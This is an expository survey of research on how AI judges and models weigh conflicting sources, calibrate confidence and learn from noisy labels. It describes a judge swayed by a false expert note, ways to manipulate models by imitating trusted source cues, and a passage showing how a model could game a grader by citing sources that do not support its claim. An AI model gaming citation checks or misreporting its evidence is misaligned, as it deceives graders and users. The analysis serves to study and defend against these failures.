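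A judge that can check the evidence can still be swayed by a false claim. In one example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with software tools had to check whether an AI agent had moved a database correctly. It confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and gave a score of 0.99. When the researchers added a false note from an "expert" saying the agent had failed, the judge confirmed the same 200 rows but lowered its score to 0.70 and failed the agent.

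One way to resist such cues is to grade claims by how independent their sources are. *GroundedGEO* (Xia, Fan et al., 2026) does this for product descriptions, which sellers can fill with invented praise. Its scale runs from 0, for a seller's own assertion, to 4, for an official certification registry. Buyer reviews count as 3, the lowest level that qualifies as independent. A claim gets its label from the strongest source that supports it, so mentioning an invented "independent test" does not raise the label unless a separate record confirms the test.

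The written ranking is clear, but automatic judges didn't apply it reliably enough. Xia and colleagues set a minimum standard in advance and compared the judges with human labels on 370 claims, and every judge fell short. The rule also has no label for a claim that one source supports and another contradicts. If one buyer confirms that a jacket is waterproof and another says that it leaks, the claim can still count as independently supported.

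### Grading how an answer uses its sources

A grader can also assess how an answer handles conflicting sources. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* does this with a six-layer decision tree for AI agents that search the web. The judge sees the question, the retrieved documents and the answer with its citations, and checks these conditions in order:

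1. The main claim cites a relevant document that exists.
2. At least two cited sources support the claim.
3. Those sources have at least two separate evidence roots.
4. If the retrieved documents conflict, the answer acknowledges it.
5. The answer specifies which source supports which position. If there is no conflict, it must instead stay within what the sources support.
6. In a conflict, the answer weighs authority, recency and consistency appropriately.

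An answer's grade is the number of the first layer it fails, or 7 if it passes every layer that applies. An answer skips the last layer if its sources agree.

The researchers applied the tree to 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant, all of which had already passed a check of the final answer. In 85 of them (33.2%), the cited links traced back to one evidence root. Another 85 answers passed every layer. Of the 54 answers that reached the fourth layer with conflicting documents, 32 didn't mention the conflict and only five passed every remaining layer. These results come from one mainly Chinese-language service and may not hold for others.

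The instructions for the last layer do rank sources by type. Official regulatory documents come first, followed by independent research institutions, credible media, corporate communications and personal blogs. But authority is only one of four criteria. The judge must also consider how recent a source is, whether its terms match the claim, and whether it confirms the claim directly or only predicts it. (The summary of the tree lists internal consistency instead of the last two.) The instructions don't rank these criteria, so they don't settle whether to prefer a newer source or a more authoritative one.

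The classes are also open to interpretation. A company's annual report could count as a corporate communication, which ranks near the bottom, or as an official document, because the law requires it. DeepWeb-Bench puts the same report in its top class. A town archive doesn't clearly fit in any class. An answer can also pass without choosing a source if it states that the evidence is too weak to decide and identifies what is missing.

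### Training a model on these grades

Using a large model to grade every answer during training is expensive, so the researchers trained smaller models to apply the tree. Their best reward model, with about 4 billion parameters, gave exactly the right grade to 83.9% of 1,160 test cases, up from 38.3% before training. A much larger model, GLM-5.3-Flash, reached 86.6% without special training but wrote more than six times as much text per case.

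These accuracy figures probably overstate how well the judges would handle hard conflicts. The researchers built each case to fail at a chosen layer or pass every layer, kept only cases that a large model graded as intended, and had experts remove 332 whose verdicts they disputed. Cases where the more authoritative source conflicts with the more recent one are among the most likely to split reviewers, so this filtering may have removed many of them. The figures show that a small model can learn the tree, but not that the tree gives a clear answer for every conflict.

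The reward model was then used to train another small model, Qwen3-8B, to write better answers from a fixed set of search results. A grade y became a reward of (y − 1)/6, so rewards ranged from 0 for grade 1 to 1 for grade 7. On 512 questions, the average grade rose from 2.83 to 4.19 when graded by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wasn't used to produce the rewards. The share of answers with grades of 5 or more rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

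Much of this gain seems to come from better basic citation. The share of answers that failed the first layer fell from 36% before training to 4% afterwards. Failing that layer is usually a sign of a missing or useless citation. Among answers that passed it, the average rose by less, from about 3.9 to 4.3. The two groups contain different questions, so this isn't an exact breakdown, but it suggests that the model improved more at citing sources than at judging between them. Only 9.8% of the trained model's answers passed every layer, double the earlier share.

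The reward measures how an answer uses its evidence, not whether the answer is true. Training used no reference answers and did not reward accuracy, and the researchers say their method should supplement a check of the final answer, not replace it. A false claim backed by two independent but mistaken sources can get a 7 if the answer presents them properly.

The tree can even work against a source precedence rule. Suppose a model answers that the invented town dates from 1840 and cites the archive. No other source gives that year, so on a literal reading the answer fails the second layer and gets a 2, which is a reward of 0.17. If the model instead answers 1842 and cites the gazetteer and a website that copied it, the answer passes the second layer but fails the third because it has only one evidence root. It gets a 3, which is a reward of 0.33.

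An answer whose main claim is that the sources disagree could cite both roots and might reach the last layer. But a model that had to commit to one year would get a higher reward for the year with more links, before the judge considered which source has more authority. If a developer added a separate reward for matching a gold label of 1840, the two rewards would push the model toward different years.

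## What models learn about which sources to trust

When a developer trains a model on labels from a source precedence rule, the model can learn which sources to trust as well as which answers to give. Suppose the gold label follows the archive whenever an archive and a gazetteer disagree. The word "archive" above a passage then predicts which answer will earn the reward, so training should make the model follow archives in new cases too. The developer may want this, but the model can also learn to trust archives more than the developer does.

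Take the earlier case in which the archive is right 90% of the time and the gazetteer 80%, with only two possible years. The archive is right in 69% of their disagreements. If three websites that did their own research, each right 60% of the time, side with the gazetteer, the chance that 1840 is correct falls to 40%. With rewards of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the answer "1840" earns these averages:

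| What the model sees | Labels checked against the truth | Labels from an archive-first rule |
|---|---|---|
| Archive against gazetteer | +0.38 | +1 |
| Archive against gazetteer and three independent websites | −0.20 | +1 |

In the first row, both kinds of label favor 1840, though the rule rewards the archive as if it were never wrong. In the second row, the labels conflict. A model trained on checked labels learns to weigh the archive against other evidence, while one trained on the rule's labels learns to ignore that evidence. A builder may have chosen the ranking only because it makes labels predictable, but the model can't learn that reason from the reward.

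### Telling "right" from "rewarded"

A model trained this way might learn that archives are usually right, or only that answers from archives get rewarded. Both lessons predict the same answers on the training questions, so a high score there can't distinguish them. A developer would need new questions on which they predict different behavior:

| Test | If the model learned "archives are usually right" | If it learned "archives are rewarded" |
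|---|---|---|
| Strong independent evidence contradicts the archive | It drops the archive's year | It keeps the archive's year |
| The prompt announces a new grader that follows the gazetteer | It still gives 1840 as the true year | It switches to 1842 |
| The year is one step in an ungraded task, such as working out which old map could show the town | It uses 1840 | It has no particular reason to use 1840 |

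Each test has a weakness. A model that wrongly learned that archives are never mistaken would also keep the archive's year in the first test. In the second test, a model might switch because it takes the announcement as an instruction. A developer should therefore run all three tests and compare the results with those of a second model trained on the same documents but with checked labels.

### Learning a source's track record

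Most of the training experiments below used text in which one source, or one kind of answer, fits the rest of the data better than another. They test whether a model can learn from such patterns. None of the experiments used verdicts from a source precedence rule, so any conclusion about reward labels is an inference.

Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two kinds of text. The first kind was questions and answers about the person behind an alias, for example that "xyz" was a queen. The second was definitions stating whom the alias stood for, such as Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always fitted the answers,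 and definitions with the second never did.

The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new people better when their definitions had the reliable tag. Favoring that tag did not improve the model's results in the second round of training, so the model must have carried the habit over from the first.

The effect was small, though it grew with model size. On one test, definitions with a third tag the model had never seen worked better than those with the reliable tag. The researchers couldn't explain this. The model may have mainly learned to distrust the bad source.

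They also varied how well the tags predicted accuracy. When the tags were uninformative, the model relied on whether each definition fitted the answers. When the tags were right 95% of the time, false definitions from the good source influenced the model more than true definitions from the bad one, even though the training answers contradicted the false ones. This is close to the first test in the table above and suggests that a strong enough cue can outweigh direct evidence about a particular claim.

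Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, measured how closely a model follows a source's record. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, that disagreed about what each chatbot does. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions without a named outlet, which matched TechNews in a set share of cases and BusinessNews in the rest. GPT-3, a 2020 model, then had to state what the other 20 chatbots do:

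| Share of unattributed descriptions that matched TechNews | How often GPT-3 gave TechNews's answer |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When TechNews was right 75% of the time, the model followed it more than 90% of the time. This helps the model get answers right, because always following TechNews would be right 75% of the time, while following it in a random 75% of cases would be right only 62.5% of the time. But it also means that a model can come close to ranking sources strictly when one is only moderately better, even if nobody wrote such a ranking.

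The same team ran a toy experiment on rewards. They fine-tuned a model on descriptions of several invented chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German. They then trained it with reinforcement learning to write movie reviews as Pangolin. Each review earned up to 1 point for positive sentiment and 10 points for being in German, though the prompt never mentioned German. After 500 updates, the model wrote in German 88% of the time, while a model that hadn't seen the descriptions of Pangolin never discovered the bonus.

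After this training, the first model tended to write in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. The descriptions had helped it find the reward, but it kept doing what had earned the reward even where the descriptions no longer applied. A published source precedence rule also describes a reward, so a model that has seen the rule in its training text might learn to satisfy it faster. That would be a drawback of publishing the rule so that outsiders can check labels, though we can't tell how large a drawback from one toy experiment.

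### Trust from agreement

Models also learn to favor some kinds of text without being deliberately trained to. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) wrote contradictory biographies of 1,000 invented people in different styles and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them. They then checked which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability. The newspaper-style version scored higher than the novel-style one in 63.9% of comparisons, and higher than the social media version in 60.7%. Newspapers and scientific reports were about even. Correctly spelled text scored higher than misspelled text 59.5% of the time.

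To find out where a model's preferences for some sources come from, researchers attributed biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some of the people, they added biographies with no named source that supported one group more often than the other. The model came to favor the group with more support, even on people for whom neither group had any. When the support was equal, it had almost no preference. The researchers also reversed the preference for newspaper style over novels by giving the novels nine supporting biographies for every one supporting the newspapers.

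A model that learns to trust sources that agree with each other is probably as vulnerable to copied claims as truth-discovery algorithms are. Majority labelling and ordinary training text would also push it toward trusting agreement, and a precedence rule that favors a lone archive would have to counteract what it had already learned.

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) suggests that models learn about types of speaker as well as individual sources. Its small experiment used equations written by truthful and untruthful agents. Researchers could predict from a model's internal state whether it would answer truthfully, but this was harder when the training data had no recognizable truthful type. If models generalize this way, labels that favor one national archive might raise a model's trust in anything that resembles an archive.

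### Which errors training filters out

The kind of errors in the labels may matter as much as their number. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The training data included no source names. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability it assigned to all possible solutions.

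When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0%. Smaller models showed no preference for it. When the wrong solutions consistently followed a false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on model size. Most of the shortfall from 50% came from differences in length, so the models had essentially no preference.

The 86-million-parameter model scored 87.4% for random errors on a more common measure, which compares the correct solution with a single wrong one. But a model that only copies frequencies can also score well, because it splits the probability of a wrong answer among many possible errors.

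A false position held by the top source in a ranking resembles the consistent false rule, while careless annotators' mistakes are more like the random errors. Training might therefore correct some of the annotators' errors and almost none of the top source's. This is an inference from small models trained to predict text, not to earn rewards. One of Krestnikov's other experiments was an exception, in which the correct solution got 55.6% against a single consistent false rule. He has no tested explanation for the difference.

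### Adding source addresses to training text

Developers can also show a model where its training text comes from by putting the web address before each document. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) does this for most of the training, then leaves the addresses out so that the model also works on text without them. The method made training faster and improved results on later tasks. Tests with scrambled addresses suggested that the main benefit came from grouping documents by source, not from recognizing the names in the addresses.

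*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens (pieces of words) to match the average score on nine tasks that a standard model reached after 100 billion. Adding quality scores or topic labels instead gave no noticeable speed-up. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with this kind of information were worse at identifying the kind of text from a short prompt, though they caught up when prompts were longer.

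These studies measured how efficiently models learn, not which source a model follows when two conflict. An address could help a model keep track of how reliable each source has been, but the model would still have to learn this from the text or the labels.

### The order that models already follow

Models favor some kinds of sources before anyone trains them on a precedence rule. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organizations, so the models couldn't already know either answer. Each fact appeared in a plain table, which removed differences in writing style.

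They first recorded the probability of each answer without any sources, then added invented sources, such as a civil registry or a local newspaper, and measured the change. "Preference" here means this change. They also presented each pair in both orders.

Government sources ranked first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media accounts last. Eleven of the 13 models favored both institutional sources over both individual ones. All the models preferred claims with any source to claims without one, and they preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

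The order resembles an official-sources-first rule, but the study doesn't show what produced it. Schuster and colleagues think models absorb human preferences from their training data. All 13 models had also been trained further to follow instructions, so labels could have contributed too. Because the facts were invented, the study can't show whether following this order makes a model right more often.

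### Repetition beats authority

The order broke down when a weaker source's claim appeared twice. Schuster and colleagues set one government source against social media accounts in three ways and measured how far the average preference shifted from a one-against-one comparison:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift, in points | Which side the models favored |
|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.90 | Social media |
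| One account, with its table shown twice | 30.04 | Social media |
| Two accounts named above one table | 6.17 | Government |

The second account in the first row added only about four points to the effect of showing the same table twice. In the third row, two accounts agreed without any repeated text, and the models still chose the government source. So the models responded mainly to repeated text, which isn't evidence. A second account might be evidence, but it had little effect on their choices.

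Instructing the models to judge credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues therefore fine-tuned one of the smallest models, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answers with repetition as without it. They minimized

L = 0.2 × D(original, new without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original, new with repetition),

where "original" means the untrained model's answer probabilities without repetition, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match. The first term keeps the model's existing preferences, and the second penalizes any change that repetition causes.

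The training used newspapers and private individuals as sources, while the tests used government and social media sources. When a government source was compared with a claim that had no source, the training and a prompt to consider credibility together cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. In that comparison, the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. In the comparison with social media, the effect fell by 78.3%.

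This is good evidence that training can change how a model responds to a source cue and that the change can carry over to new kinds of sources. But the training target was the model's own earlier behavior, so a model that favored the wrong source at the start would do so more consistently after training. The tests also used multiple-choice questions without step-by-step reasoning, so the result may not hold for a model that searches and writes long answers.

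### Naming the better source isn't the same as following it

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model's stated preference was the opposite of the one its answers showed. Asking a model to rank its sources is therefore a poor way to check what it learned in training.

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found a similar gap with invented documents in the style of Britannica, *The New York Times*, Reddit, fan fiction and other sources. Every model could identify the better sources. But when the only relevant document was fan fiction or an anonymous rant, and the models were instructed to ignore untrustworthy sources, every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the document's claim almost every time.

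The models tested did much better when a reliable document contradicted an unreliable one. Models that reason step by step did best, apparently because they could assess each source before answering. The strongest models in the test, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so current models may do better.

### Users against documents

Models also have to weigh what a user says against retrieved documents and their own knowledge. Li, Chu and colleagues tested 27 models on questions about everyday knowledge and mathematics in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026). They added right or wrong claims and attributed them to a user, a document or both.

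They then estimated how much a correct claim from each source raised the odds of a correct answer, and divided the user's figure by the document's. Documents had more influence (a ratio below 1) in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset.

Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, usually strengthened the preference for documents. The average ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.85 for Llama models and from 0.95 to 0.84 for Qwen3 models. Individual models varied a good deal:

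| Model | Everyday knowledge, before | Everyday knowledge, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.28 | 1.09 | 1.20 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.22 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B, without thinking | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 8B, with thinking | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

Qwen3 8B went against the general trend on mathematics by moving toward users. Li, Chu and colleagues suggest that post-training may reward reliance on authoritative sources, but didn't test this. Post-training changes many things at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any labelling rule.

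An earlier study, *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite preference. It gave six older models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama 2, one passage from a user and a conflicting one from a database. Wrong information misled the models up to three times as often when it came from the user. The newer Llama 3 8B still had this bias.

The two studies' results may differ because the studies used different models and presented the claims differently, with full passages in the earlier study and brief assertions in the later one. A model's preference between users and documents seems to depend on such details, so developers should measure it in the setting where they will deploy the model.

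Models can also learn to judge claims instead of favoring a source. Li, Chu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on questions with right and wrong claims from both users and documents, using the true answer as the label. The source of a claim therefore didn't reveal which answer would match the label. The table shows how often a correct claim fixed a wrong answer and how often a wrong claim made the model abandon a right one:

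| Model | Correct claim fixed a wrong answer | Wrong claim spoiled a right answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, before | 92% | 82% | 10 points |
| Qwen3 8B, after | 65% | 33% | 32 points |
| Llama 3 8B, before | 86% | 75% | 11 points |
| Llama 3 8B, after | 65% | 41% | 24 points |

Both models became less likely to accept outside claims, whether right or wrong, but the drop was much larger for wrong ones. This made them better at telling the two apart, but they also rejected more useful corrections. Instructions alone had mixed effects. Telling Qwen3 8B, in its thinking mode, to rely only on the user lowered the share of right answers it kept after seeing a wrong claim from 45.3% to 33.2%. Telling it to rely only on its own knowledge raised the share to 56.5%, and it still accepted correct claims as readily as before.

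This training depends on the model knowing enough to judge the claim. It would know little about an obscure founding year, and the source might be the best evidence available. Li, Guo and colleagues found that models did little better than chance at picking the more trustworthy of two closely matched passages, so the researchers had a program look up the disputed facts with a search engine instead.

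### Gaming the cue

Someone who wants to spread a false claim can imitate any cue that a model has learned to trust, such as the style of a newspaper. The experiments on biographies suggest that a model trained on the text would then be somewhat more likely to adopt the claim. Models in the SMeL Test also did worse with real news articles, where reliable and unreliable sources look alike, than with invented documents in very different styles.

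Good wording can have a similar effect. When Li, Chu and colleagues replaced brief assertions with claims written to suit each question, the ratio of user to document influence rose from about 0.85 to nearly 1, meaning the two sources influenced the models almost equally.

A false label can also affect which sources a model credits. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) found that Mistral, Llama 3 and GPT-4 were more likely to credit their answers to documents labelled as human-written, even when a model had written those documents. A publisher could exploit this by adding a human byline to model-written text.

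A slower method is to build a good record first. The invented newspapers in *Formality is Favored* gained influence by agreeing with other texts about some people, and models then favored their claims about other people, which no other text supported. A website could similarly publish thousands of accurate founding dates and a few false ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' result with tags that were right 95% of the time suggests that the site's good record would make models more likely to accept the false dates.

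The model itself can also learn to game the cue. If a grader gives extra reward for citing a top-ranked source, a model can answer 1842 from the gazetteer and cite the town's archive, which actually gives 1840. It can also describe a press release as a regulatory filing. Suppose the grader adds 0.2 to the reward for citing an archive, but subtracts 1 if it opens the citation and finds that the archive doesn't support the claim. If it opens a share q of the citations, a false one earns on average

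0.2(1 − q) − q = 0.2 − 1.2q.

This is positive whenever the grader checks fewer than one citation in six. A model doesn't need to plan the deception for this to happen, because training reinforces whatever earns more. The calculation shows only what the reward would encourage, not how often models do it. A grader can remove the incentive by giving no credit for a citation until it has found the claim in the cited text. (The small model trained on the evidence-grounding tree in the previous section faced a partial check of this kind, because the grader had the retrieved documents.)

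Checking citations stops a model from inventing support, but it doesn't stop the model from following an archive that is wrong. To teach a model not to follow a mistaken archive, a developer needs some training questions where independent evidence has shown the top source to be wrong, with labels that follow the evidence. A handful may not be enough, because in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment the tag still outweighed the evidence when the tag was wrong 5% of the time.

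## What models learn about uncertainty

A source precedence rule can also make a model overconfident. Suppose the top-ranked source, an archive, is right on 80 of 100 disputed items, and the gold label follows it on all 100. A model that has learned the rule and can recall the archive's answers can predict every label, so it becomes 100% confident. It looks perfectly calibrated on the benchmark because all its answers match the labels. But only 80 of those answers are true, so its confidence is 20 percentage points too high.

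The training has worked as designed. A model minimizes log loss by reporting the label's own probabilities, as the earlier proof for soft labels showed. Here the probabilities are

P(label = archive's answer) = 1,

P(truth = archive's answer) = 0.8,

and only the first affects the loss. A model that knew the archive's record and reported 80% would score worse. The table uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better.

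| Model's confidence | Brier score against the labels | Brier score against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The overconfident model scores better on the benchmark, although the other model is better calibrated to the truth. This problem is easy to miss if the 100 disputed items are part of a 1,000-question test whose other labels are correct, because the average overconfidence is then only two points.

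### Majority labels and soft labels

Majority labels have the same effect when a model can predict the vote. A model given five pages, four of which list 1842, can learn to predict 1842 as the label, whether or not that date is right. On the 2011 flight data, a model trained to predict majority labels would be overconfident by about 50 percentage points on values with 50% to 60% support, since only half of those values were correct.

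Votes among people are harder to predict, but a larger panel would make the model more confident even when opinion is just as divided. If 70% of qualified annotators would choose 1842, Condorcet's formula gives that label a 78.4% chance of winning the vote with a panel of three and a 92.2% chance with eleven.

Soft labels help only if their probabilities are accurate. If the invented town is one of the 100 disputed items, 1842 has a 20% chance of being the correct year. The earlier soft labels of 80% (from counting sources) and 50% (from counting evidence roots) are 60 and 30 percentage points too high. To get 20%, someone has to check how often the archive is right in disputes.

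The training method matters too. A developer could try to use a soft label in reinforcement learning by giving a reward of 0.8 for "1840" and 0.2 for "1842". If the model answers 1840 a share x of the time, its average reward is

0.8x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.2 + 0.6x.

This is highest at x = 1, so the model learns to answer 1840 every time, just as it would with a single gold label. There is some evidence that reward training increases confidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work that found models were well calibrated after training on example answers but overconfident after training on rewards. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared successive training stages of four open models and found that training on preferences between answers raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9.3 points on average, while accuracy hardly changed.

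Developers can instead have the model state its confidence and reward it for being calibrated. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes one such method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards. But if the reward depends on how well the stated confidence predicts a match with the gold label, the model still does best by stating the probability of a match, which is 100% under the archive rule.

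Calibration rewards can also teach a model to stop answering. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model abstained on 3.1% of mathematics problems before training, 98.8% after training with a plain Brier reward, and 99.9% after training with a log-loss reward. This is likely because a model can get a perfect calibration score by giving no answer and stating zero confidence. Two modified rewards kept abstention below 1%.

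### When guessing pays

A model's confidence affects whether it should answer at all. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. A model with probability p of being marked correct expects

p − c(1 − p)

from answering, which is above zero when p is greater than c/(1 + c). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. With no penalty, any guess with a chance of being right beats abstaining.

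Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that scoring that gives no credit for "I don't know" is a major reason why models state falsehoods confidently. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine, including Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for that answer, and the tenth gave partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is scored the same way and is also used as training data. A model that declines to answer then gets no reward, so training directly favors guessing.

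Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty, or an equivalent confidence threshold, in the question. They tested this in a 2026 *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, with four models and all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tried a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers are inconsistent:

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | Score with penalty and safeguard |
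|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard looks harmful when models are graded on plain accuracy and helpful when errors are penalized. It also helped when the penalty applied but the question didn't mention it, so this result supports penalizing errors more than it supports announcing the penalty. Announcing the penalty did make the models more cautious, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

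### Replies to Kalai and colleagues

Moon questions whether models follow a stated threshold. He tested 12 checkpoints (saved versions) of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold at 75%, telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without the instruction, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, the opposite of what the rule requires. The models also barely responded to the threshold when the prompt stated the probability that their answer was correct.

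These are small models, and the four in the *Nature* study did abstain more as the threshold rose. But Moon's results show that a high abstention rate isn't evidence that a model is weighing its confidence against the rule. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models with stated penalties of up to 100 points per error. Moon counts it among the studies in which stated penalties had only a partial effect on abstention.

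Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, object that abstaining discards too many correct answers, because even a calibrated model may be unable to distinguish them from its wrong ones. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate had to discard 52% of its correct answers to reduce that rate to 5%. They recommend that models instead give uncertain answers in wording that reflects their confidence.

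Yona and colleagues set contested claims aside, and their proposal wouldn't fix the archive problem. A model that has learned to be certain that the archive is right would honestly express that certainty. They call such confident errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them. In this case, the model would need to know how often the archive is wrong.

### Which tests penalize errors

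Newer tests still differ on the penalty. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a point for each wrong answer on its 6,000 questions. When the test came out, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have ranked fourth. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly than Claude 4.1 Opus (39% against 36%), but when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time instead of abstaining. That implies a score of about −10 out of 100, compared with Claude's 4.8.

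*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) varies the penalty with the requested confidence. At a threshold of 85%, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. *Composition Collapse* (2026) marks abstention on real-world facts as incorrect. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses accuracy as its main metric for short answers, though it acknowledges that guessing is the best strategy under that metric. An invented figure in one of DeepWeb-Bench's "not available" cells earns no credit but brings no further penalty.

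Penalties for wrong answers discourage a model from guessing the label, but they don't correct a model that can predict incorrect labels. With a penalty of 9, a model that follows the archive on all 100 disputed items scores 100 on the benchmark. If the archive is wrong on 20 of those items, the model's score against the truth is 80 − 9 × 20 = −100, much worse than if it had abstained. A higher penalty widens the gap between the two scores without giving the model any reason to abstain.

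### Grading "sources differ: 1840 or 1842"

A model that reports the dispute can get any of three grades, depending on the grader's instructions. If the gold label is 1840, these are the likely results:

- Incorrect: *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) and *SealQA* (2025) use instructions like SimpleQA's original ones.
- Not attempted: Haas and colleagues use this grade for answers that don't commit to one year, but "probably 1840, though one source gives 1842" could be correct.
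- Correct: *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) accepts any answer that "covers" the reference and tells the grader to ignore linguistic cues.

Other instructions don't make clear how to grade an answer that reports a dispute. *Cortex* (2026) grades a "contradictory" answer as incorrect and one that is too vague to make a factual claim as not attempted. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, a reply that expresses uncertainty about which of two philosophers is right, then names both, counts as not attempted. An answer that confidently reports a dispute doesn't express that uncertainty, so the example may not apply.

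In training, these grades have very different effects. Take a model that thinks the gold label is 1840 with probability 60% and 1842 with probability 40%. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1, it can expect:

| Reply | Average reward |
|---|---|
| "1840" | +0.2 |
| "1842" | −0.2 |
| Both years, graded incorrect | −1 |
| Both years, graded not attempted | 0 |
| Both years, graded correct | +1 |

If a grader marks a reply incorrect for reporting that sources disagree about a year, giving even the less likely year has a higher expected score than describing the disagreement accurately. Training would then teach the model to omit disputes it could accurately report.

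A grade of "not attempted" for a reply that gives both years is better but still not enough. When only two years are possible, the likelier one has at least a 50% chance of being correct, so naming it never has an expected reward below zero. Mentioning the dispute therefore scores no better on average unless the penalty for errors is higher. At 60% confidence, the penalty would have to exceed 1.5. "I don't know" also gets the same reward as giving both years and their sources, even though the second reply is far more useful. Counting that reply as correct would let a model get credit by listing several years for every question.

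A developer could give a reply that reports the dispute its own reward, say 0.5. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, reporting the dispute earns more reward on average than answering when the model's confidence in the likelier label is below 75%. But a model that can predict the archive rule is 100% confident in the label and would still give one year. To train it to report disputes, the developer has to make "disputed" the gold label for items where the references disagree.

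### Training on wrong labels

Experiments, mostly in mathematics, have measured how much wrong labels harm reinforcement learning with checkable answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) corrupted answers at random, for example by adding a small number or changing the sign. Training still worked well with 60% of the labels wrong, but with 90% wrong it worked less well than training on a single correct example.

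*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used a harder kind of error, replacing the correct answer with the model's own most frequent wrong one. With 2,048 training examples and up to 30% wrong labels, models in most settings performed nearly as well as with clean labels. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels wrong. A Llama model learned wrong mathematics answers almost as fast as right ones, which suggests memorization.

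*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, finding measurable losses when 20% to 30% of labels were wrong and no safe level of wrong labels. On AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, training on entirely wrong labels left accuracy 11.4% below the clean result and shortened the average solution from 1,343 to 932 tokens. The papers may disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since accuracy can be measurably below the clean result and still "close" to it.

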